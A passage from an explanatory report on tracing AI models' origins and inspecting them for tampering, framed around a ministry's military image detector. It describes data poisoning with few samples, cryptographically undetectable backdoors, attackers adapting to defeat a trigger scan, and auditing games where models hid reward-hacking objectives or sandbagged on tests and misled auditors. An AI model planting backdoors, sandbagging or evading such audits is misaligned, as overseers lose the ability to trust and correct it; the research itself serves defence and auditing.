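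The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the parent model's training examples, then correlates these probabilities with the examples' positions in the training order. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but over a million examples a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Fine-tuning can therefore hide a model's origin from this test, but the three models with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting the parent's original training text.

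The test requires the parent's training data in its original order, which usually only the parent's developer has. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The same test can expose errors in a development record. According to its documentation, the open model Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a text collection with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the version with duplicates. Researchers commonly use this model to study how training works, so a wrong entry in its documentation could have misled many of them.

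### Testing for a single training item

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular item was in its training set. A simple test measures the model's loss on the item and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. But a model may also have a low loss on a picture that was not in its training set if the picture is easy to recognise, such as one of a tank in full view in the desert. Stronger tests correct for this by training many reference models, some with the item and some without it, and checking which group the model being tested resembles.

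In early controlled experiments on large language models, membership inference often barely outperformed guessing, according to *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Michael Duan and colleagues, and other work cited in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues. To find out whether the membership tests had been too weak or the task was too hard, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each, to run one of the strongest known tests.

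They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With typical training, in which the model sees each example once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. The task itself therefore appears hard, at least for models trained this way.

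More passes through the training data made members easier to find. In a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The contractor's detector made 30 passes through its images, so it may reveal more about them than a typical language model reveals about its text. But the ministry would have to train its own reference detectors, which would require the contractor's training method and a suitable pool of images. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models in most of their experiments.

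An average such as the AUC does not show how far to trust a positive result. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should instead report how many members a test finds when it rarely raises false alarms. How common members are matters too. Suppose a test detects 5 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members, and the ministry applies it to 1,000 archive images, of which the contractor used 100. The test flags 5 of those 100 images and 9 of the other 900, so a positive result is right in 5 cases out of 14:

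P(member | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

If the contractor had used half of the images, the same test would be correct about 83 per cent of the time. In the pool that Hayes and colleagues used, half of the items were in the training set, as were 713 of the 1,000 items with the highest scores. A ministry searching a large archive for a few stolen photographs should expect a much lower success rate from the same test.

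This calculation also assumes that the investigator knows the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can know it for a large commercial model. To measure it, an investigator would have to retrain the model in the same way without the disputed item and see how it behaves. Outsiders do not have the full dataset or the training procedure, and retraining would cost too much even if they did.

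Some researchers estimate the rate from items that the model cannot have seen, such as news articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that these items differ from the disputed one in other ways. A test might appear to recognise training data when it is only separating old articles from new ones. Similarly, if the ministry used this year's drone pictures as examples the model had not been trained on, the test might only be detecting a new camera.

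Rezaei and Liu (2022) report in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests also often flag items outside the training data that closely resemble an item in it. Successive frames from a drone video look almost the same, so a positive result might show that the contractor used footage from a particular flight, but not which frame.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem of false alarms. Its method can be added to existing tests and limits the expected share of wrong results among the items flagged. But it still has to estimate how likely each item is to be a non-member. In a dispute over a commercial model, the supplier could challenge that estimate on the grounds that Zhang and colleagues give.

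Data owners can avoid the problem by preparing before anyone trains on their data. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a randomly chosen marker, called a canary, to each item before publishing it. The exercise archive could stamp each image with a faint pattern picked at random from a set of 1,000. The ministry would later measure the detector's loss on the same image with each of the 1,000 patterns. If the image was not used to train the detector, the chance that the real pattern gives the lowest loss is at most 1 in 1,000. The test works only if the pattern survives the contractor's cropping and resizing, and if training leaves a detectable trace of it.

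Canaries, like the shuffle and training-order tests, have a valid false-alarm rate because somebody made a random choice, which lets the tester calculate what chance alone would produce. Nobody chooses at random whether the contractor uses an ordinary photograph, so the tester can't calculate a false-alarm rate for it this way.

### Estimating what the data was like

An investigator who cannot identify individual items in the training data may still learn what kinds of data the developers used. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) does this for language models by examining the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by finding the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merging the pair into one token, and repeating this thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so the list ranks what was common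 in the text. If fragments of French words were merged earlier than expected for an English-only text, the text probably contained a lot of French.

In tests on known mixtures, the method recovered the proportions precisely. Applied to commercial models, it estimated that 39 per cent of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 47 per cent for Mistral Nemo. For GPT-3.5 and Claude, it estimated that about 60 per cent was computer code. These figures describe the tokenizers' training data, and developers may train the model itself on a different mixture. The ministry's detector processes images, not text, so it has no tokenizer to examine.

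Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They took a large collection of public documents, used the fine-tuned model to label them, and calculated how training on each one would change the base model's weights. They then chose documents that together would move its weights towards those of the fine-tuned model.

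The calculation is easy to follow with two weights. Suppose fine-tuning raised the first weight by 3 and the second by 1. Document A would change the weights by (2, 1) and document B by (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives:

A: 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7

B: −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1

Document A pushes the model in the right direction, and document B pushes it slightly in the wrong direction. Choosing documents by score alone worked badly because many of the highest-scoring ones were near-copies of one another, so the researchers added documents one at a time, taking account of those already chosen.

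They tested the method on models that sort text into categories, choosing replacement training data from Wikipedia passages:

| Task | Accuracy with random passages | Accuracy with chosen passages | Accuracy with the real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 categories | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Factual articles, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

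The chosen passages were useful substitutes, but they were not the documents the developers had used, which illustrates the non-uniqueness described earlier. Results improved when the researchers added some of the real training data to the public collection. This suggests that the method may be able to find leaked documents.

The ministry could try something similar with the detector, since it can download the base model. If the chosen images contained no night scenes, that might hint at a gap in the contractor's data, but the evidence would be weak because the result also depends on which images the ministry searched. The method also needs the base model's weights, so if the contractor has not named the base model, the ministry must identify it first.

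### Recovering design choices

Anyone with a model's weights can usually tell its basic design, because the sizes and labels of the grids of numbers in the files show how many layers the network has and how wide each one is. Outsiders who see only a model's outputs can learn less, though Nikolić and colleagues note that researchers have extracted parameters from commercial models available only as a service.

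Zhu and colleagues also worked out part of how Meta had pruned a larger language model to make a small one, Llama 3.2-3B. Pruning means removing parts of a model and training what remains. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and identified which of the larger model's 32 layers Meta had probably kept to make the smaller model's 28. Within the first layer, Meta appeared to have kept 8,192 of 14,336 hidden units, spread evenly across the whole range.

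The comparison does not show why Meta kept those layers and units, and none of these methods recovers training settings such as the learning rate.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to settle a claim about a model's ancestry. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from its competitor Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei's research laboratory denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model.

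Yoon and colleagues examined four grids of weights in every layer, all from the part of the network that relates words in a text to one another. They calculated each grid's standard deviation, which measures how widely its weights vary, and adjusted the results to make different models comparable. If the results for two models followed a similar pattern from layer to layer, they treated this as a sign of common ancestry.

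This measure has an advantage over the basic shuffle test. Reordering the numbers in a grid does not change their standard deviation, so a developer could not hide a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units. But the measure discards nearly all the information in the weights. Grids that have nothing else in common can have the same standard deviation, so two companies that use similar designs and training methods might produce similar patterns independently.

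Judging how often that happens would require many unrelated models for comparison. The paper lists 14 models. Nine are Alibaba's, one is Pangu, and three of the other four belong to the Llama family. That is a small basis for deciding how much similarity is normal, especially since Nikolić and colleagues found that their output test became unreliable with few controls.

The similarity Yoon and colleagues reported justified an investigation, but it does not prove copying. The more robust test by Zhu and colleagues would give better evidence, because it compares individual units and works on models with different designs. Alibaba could also run the training-order test if it still has Qwen's data in its original order. Huawei could answer the charge most directly by letting an independent auditor replay parts of Pangu's training from saved checkpoints, including the random starting weights.

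### Why defence buyers need to know

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that such models are already widely used but that "much of that use is hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

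*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. These examples are civilian, but a defence contractor can download the same models, and a ministry that buys from a domestic company may assume that the AI is domestic too.

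Rules about suppliers do not solve this problem on their own. When it announced the investigation in April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee noted that its chairman and others had urged the Department of War to list the AI developer DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, which would restrict the department's ability to contract with them. But if an American contractor fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and sold it under a new name, officials who checked only the contractor's name would not notice the model's origin.

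Ancestry tests suit this situation well because anyone can download the suspected parent model. If the contract gives the ministry the detector's weights, an engineer can compare them with those of every popular open-weight model. If the ministry can see only the detector's outputs, it must rely on the weaker behavioural test and find suitable controls. The ministry usually could not use the training-order test, because few developers of open-weight models publish their training data.

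The tests would miss some connections that matter to buyers, such as one model having been trained on another's outputs. The House report also accuses Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way. Weight comparisons do not detect such copying, whichever country's model was copied, so finding no match would not prove that the detector had learned nothing from a foreign model.

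Engineers may also have used a foreign model to help build the detector, even if that model is not the detector's parent. The House Select Committee on China notes that Anysphere reportedly built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor tool, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the contractor's engineers used Composer 2 to write their training script, an official could not discover this from the detector's weights. An official who saw "Composer 2" in the list of AI models that the Department of War now requires would not learn of the reported link to Moonshot from that entry.

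A ministry that knows which base models its systems were built from can work out which licences apply and which published flaws to check for. If researchers discover a fault in a popular base model after the purchase, the ministry can quickly find the systems that may have inherited it. Ancestry alone does not show whether a model is dangerous, because a Chinese base model may be harmless and a domestic one may have serious faults.

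The table below sets out how much an investigator can recover without a development record.

| What the investigator wants to know | What is needed | How far it is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of the layers | Weights | Recoverable |
| Whether the model is related to a particular published model | Both sets of weights | Recoverable, unless the supplier has disguised the link well |
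| The same, without the weights | Outputs and good control models | Partly: the test misses some links and reports some false ones |
| Which layers the developers kept when pruning a known parent | Both sets of weights | Recoverable in the cases tested |
| Mix of languages and code behind a language model | Tokenizer | Partly: the model's own data may differ from the tokenizer's |
| Whether developers used a particular item | Outputs, and ideally a canary or memorised text | Partly: strong evidence with a canary or memorised text, otherwise weak |
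| What the fine-tuning data was like | Base and fine-tuned weights, and a large pool of similar data | Partly: the method finds substitutes, not the originals |
| The complete training set | Development record | Unrecoverable from the model |
| Abandoned runs, rejected versions and deleted data | Development record | Generally unrecoverable from the model |
| Why the developers made their choices | Development record or testimony | Unrecoverable from the model |

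## Looking for planted or unintended behaviour

An ancestry test might show which base model the detector came from, but not whether anyone tampered with either model. Much of the demand for traceability in military supply chains comes from the worry about tampering. A ministry that cannot trace a model to its sources would like to inspect the finished model instead to establish that nobody put anything harmful into it.

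The main fear is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose somebody altered the ministry's detector to ignore any tank with a certain symbol on its turret. The detector would still find 95 per cent of the tanks in the desert test, because none of those tanks carries the symbol.

### How little poisoned data can be enough

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

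Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pre-trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Models of every size learned the planted behaviour from 250 documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

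Spot checks would probably miss so few documents. If the largest model's 260 billion tokens were split into 1,000-token documents, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. The contractor's 40,000 images are easier to check. If 250 were poisoned, a random sample of 400 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one, although the inspector would still have to recognise it.

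In the main experiment, the models showed a mild behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. In a second experiment, a model switched from English to German. The researchers chose these behaviours partly because they could measure them during pre-training. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

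Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviour planted in pre-training survives the safety training that normally follows, though further training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor. They tested only language models, so their figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to image detectors.

Signed records give limited protection here, because an image that was already poisoned when the contractor signed the record would pass the check.

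### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build some backdoored models that no efficient test can tell apart from clean ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

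Write h for a clean model, h′ for a backdoored one and T for a test that returns 1 when it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient T:

| P(T(h′) = 1) − P(T(h) = 1) | ≈ 0

The difference between a test's alarm rates for clean and backdoored models becomes negligible as the attacker's secret key gets longer. A test that raises an alarm for 3 per cent of clean models would then do so for about 3 per cent of backdoored ones. Anyone with the key can still change a backdoored model's answer by altering the input very slightly.

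The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs and study the outputs. This version applies to any classifier and assumes that digital signatures are secure. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. So if the contractor runs the detector on its own computers, the ministry cannot rule out such a backdoor by sending more pictures. This proof does not cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice how the attacker altered the model.

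In the white-box version, the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, but still cannot find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model. One passes its inputs through a fixed set of random functions and learns how to combine the results, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proofs assume that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about finding hidden patterns in random data.

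The ministry's detector is a deep network whose developers adjusted all its layers in training, so the white-box proofs do not cover it. They do not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor perfectly in such a network, how common backdoors are, or how hard an ordinary one is to find.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to deep networks that have a fixed random first layer and meet certain limits on the other layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether such a network has a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where an outsider can efficiently outperform the person who holds the key. They cite another recent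 result for pre-trained image classifiers, which are closer to the ministry's detector, but it depends on different assumptions.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences against backdoors don't require finding them first. One is to verify the training itself. The white-box backdoors of 2022 involve tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the check must cover those too. The ministry could supply the numbers, or several organisations could generate them jointly. Verification works if the ministry has specified the training method and is paying only for computing power. It is much harder with a contractor hired for its expertise, because the contractor makes many of the decisions itself.

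The ministry could also train the delivered model a little further on clean data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their black-box backdoors can survive this. It could instead run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and combine the answers, which may disrupt a trigger. But the ministry would have to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

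Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a method with stronger guarantees, based on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15 per cent of its sums wrong. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program calculate:

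37 + 20 = 57

45 − 20 = 25

57 + 25 = 82

An attacker who corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user almost never enters that sum. Each of the three steps has a 15 per cent chance of failing, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. The user can make errors rare by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

This works because the known structure of addition lets the user replace one sum with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has shown that recognising armoured vehicles in photographs follows such a form, so the ministry cannot rely on these proofs for its detector.

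In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They found that defence against them is impossible when the models are complex enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it.

### What backdoor detectors achieve

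Most attackers would not use a method with a mathematical guarantee, so practical detectors are still useful. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the training. Evaluators built sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the test models.

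Two approaches worked best in the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off suspicious behaviour. It takes more computing but was arguably the more successful of the two.

A reconstructed trigger can also be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, one team reconstructed triggers planted in an image classifier. Survey participants then picked what each one showed from eight options. 92 per cent correctly identified a clownfish, but 5 per cent identified a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing.

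Detectors that scored well on some backdoors did not always do well on others. In one round, four detectors separated clean and backdoored language models perfectly, but the triggers in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than chance. In an earlier round, however, detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. A weak backdoor could still be valuable in war, since an enemy would benefit from painting a symbol on all its tanks even if it hid only half of them.

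Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Reese and colleagues attribute this to "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. If the ministry's detector had learned to treat any long flat roof as a sign of an armoured vehicle, a search might discover that. The finding would be useful, but it would not show whether someone had planted the fault or the contractor had trained the detector on too few pictures of buses.

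Engineers who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it fully. The TrojAI teams reduced the effect of known backdoors, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining tests with careful data sourcing, provenance checks and monitoring in service.

### Experiments with hidden objectives

Some researchers test the people who look for hidden behaviour, as well as their tools. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate even to recipes it didn't suit.

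*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. The training data was especially valuable because it included documents describing the errors, so a team could find the errors by searching the text. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result supports asking a supplier for both the weights and the training data.

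If the supplier refuses to share the data, an earlier version of the model can provide some of the same clues. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to words before and after fine-tuning. On a model from this kind of auditing game, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in another of the supposed errors.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder experiment, on models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the harmless ones odd habits to mislead the searchers. A second team, which had the weights but no information about the training, could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly.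 It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that sandbagged.

The searchers then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They exposed Cedar by showing it one correct answer to a test question, after which its scores rose sharply. But they still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. In later analysis, training on one correct example of the relevant task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The rules barred the searchers from identifying the original models, which a ministry could try to do with ancestry tests.

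Human auditing games are slow and hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts. These figures are generous because the agent could make ten guesses per attempt and needed only one to be right.

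Tools that examined the models' internal workings did less well than the best prompting tools. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour, averaging 51.3 per cent across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had stronger training against confessing it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

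### Traces that fine-tuning leaves

Searchers who have both a fine-tuned model and its parent can compare them internally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates as it processes an input. They gave both models the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens:

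average difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − parent activation)

They then translated these differences into related words. They also added the differences to the model's activations to see how its writing changed. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking produced words about cooking, even though the web text was unrelated to baking.

An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 test models, after sending at most five prompts. The best agent without them did so for 39 per cent, with up to 50 prompts. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through the subliminal learning described earlier. The agent identified this preference from the activation results alone.

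However, the test models were artificial, each fine-tuned on a very narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose.

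The contractor's dataset of 40,000 pictures of military exercises is fairly narrow, so the detector trained on it might contain traces of this kind. More realistic fine-tuning of models that handle both images and text left weaker but partly detectable traces. But if a comparison turned up "tanks in a desert", it would only confirm what the ministry already knew. A few poisoned images among thousands of ordinary ones might leave no readable trace.

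### How much an empty search proves

When a search finds a suspected trigger, a tester can check it by painting the symbol on a tank and seeing whether the detector misses the tank. A search that finds nothing can't be checked this way, and its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a backdoor if one existed. The odds formula used earlier to compare two possible histories of a model also applies here.

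Suppose the ministry initially puts the probability that a model contains a backdoor at 2 per cent. Its search misses 10 per cent of ordinary backdoors and raises no alarm for 95 per cent of clean models. If the search finds nothing, the probability of an ordinary backdoor falls to about 0.2 per cent. But if an attacker has designed the backdoor so that the search also finds nothing in 95 per cent of backdoored models, the probability stays at 2 per cent. The undetectable backdoors of 2022 have this effect on every efficient test in the settings the proofs cover.

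An attacker who knows how a particular search works can defeat it without advanced cryptography. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that looks for triggers using only a small language model's weights. The scan found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but in none of the 16 planted by an attacker who had adapted to it. If the scan finds nothing, testers therefore have little evidence that a supplier who knew how it worked did not plant a backdoor.

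A ministry should ask its testers which planted faults they have previously found with the same method, in what kinds of model and with what access. If they had found painted-symbol triggers in every one of a large set of trial detectors, finding nothing in the real detector would be good evidence that it had no similar trigger, but very weak evidence against a trigger that depended on the time of day.

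## Explaining a model's outputs and inner workings

An investigator looking into the school-bus alert knows which picture the detector got wrong and wants to know why, whereas testers searching for a backdoor do not know whether one exists. Different methods for explaining a known mistake start from the picture, the training images, the numbers inside the network or, for language models, the model's written reasoning.

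### Which parts of the picture mattered

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The parts of an image can be single pixels or larger patches, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map. The investigator needs the image and a detector to run it through, and some methods also require the detector's weights.

The simplest method calculates a gradient, as training does, but for the pixels instead of the weights. The gradient shows precisely how a slight change to any one pixel would affect the detector's score, but an investigator seldom cares about such small changes.

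LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, considers larger changes. It divides the picture into m patches, hides random selections of them and runs the detector on each altered copy. It then fits a simple formula to the scores:

score ≈ b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fit gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original picture. The patch's attribution is aᵢ. A value of 0.45 for the roof means that hiding the roof lowers the score by about 0.45 in pictures close to the original. The formula is only a local approximation, and it can mislead when patches interact. If either the roof or the dust behind the bus is enough to cause the alert alone, hiding just one of them changes the score little, so both may look unimportant.

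SHAP handles such combinations with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. It adds the parts of the picture in every possible order and averages what each part contributes when it arrives. Suppose the detector gives the bus picture a score of 0.70. With both the roof and the dust hidden, the score is 0.10. It is 0.50 with only the roof visible and 0.20 with only the dust. The Shapley values are:

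roof: [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.20)] / 2 = 0.45

dust: [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.15

The two parts' values add up to 0.60, the difference between the score with both parts visible and the score with both hidden. A picture with 100 patches has about 10³⁰ combinations of visible and hidden patches, so SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of them.

LIME and SHAP both have to fill in any image patch they hide. If the software fills it with black, the detector may respond to the black rectangle as it would to an open hatch, in which case part of the attribution comes from the fill.

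### How far to trust a heat map

A heat map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several popular methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, and by training networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests, but some of the maps hardly did. The paper compares them to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

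Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). When a network had been trained on random labels and could only guess at digits, many of the other methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero. A map that traced the outline of the bus might therefore persuade an investigator even if it contained no information about the detector.

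*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends these tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, as the ministry's detector does, and finds that explanations for one such network, EfficientDet-D0, pass. It also describes a reformulated test that uses pictures combining several objects. Some of the methods that failed in 2018 pass this version, so whether a method passes depends partly on the choice of test. The ministry can run its own test by scrambling the weights in a copy of the detector and making the heat map again. If the new map still highlights the roof, the ministry can learn little about the real detector from the original map.

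Even a map that does depend on the model may not answer the investigator's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties shared by SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method. The attributions are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black picture. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

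Two bus detectors whose only feature is the brightness of the roof show the difficulty. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the baseline is black. Both detectors score 0.10 for a black roof and 0.70 for the actual roof, which has a brightness of 0.5. Detector A's score rises steadily with brightness, while detector B's climbs to 0.90 at a brightness of 0.4 and then falls. Completeness requires both attributions to be 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, even though painting the roof slightly brighter would raise A's score and lower B's. The attribution depends on the score for a black roof, which is far from the picture the investigator cares about.

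The theorem generalises this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to tell from the attributions whether the score responds to a small change in the roof. Call the lowest probability of a correct "yes", over all the models that do respond, the sensitivity, and the lowest probability of a correct "no", over all those that do not, the specificity. For any complete and linear method, and any model class rich enough to include ordinary neural networks:

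specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, and the formula allows no better combination. Plain gradients avoid this problem if the change is small enough.

This result covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two gradient methods could outperform them on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weaker evidence about an area as large as a roof, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

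*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for extremely simple functions if some features are correlated. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. Neighbouring pixels of a roof are strongly correlated, which is a reason to score the roof as one group instead of scoring its several thousand pixels separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. An investigator who wants to know whether the roof's colour matters can recolour it in the image in 50 shades and see which ones cause an alert, which takes a few seconds of computing and requires no theory of attribution. A heat map can still help the investigator choose what to recolour.

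### The tank detector that learned the weather

In a much-repeated story about a detector very similar to the ministry's, the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. The network perfectly sorted the photographs held back from training, but did no better than chance on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

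This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects many versions and finds no original source for any of them. In some versions the tanks were photographed in sunshine instead of under cloud. In others the tanks were Soviet or made of plywood, or the network had picked up on how the film was developed. The story most likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody is known to have confirmed his suggestion.

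The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose 1964 paper described their system for finding tanks in aerial photographs. Their processing removed absolute brightness from the pictures, which makes the fault in the story unlikely. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The records that might have answered Fredkin's question therefore stayed secret while people repeated it.

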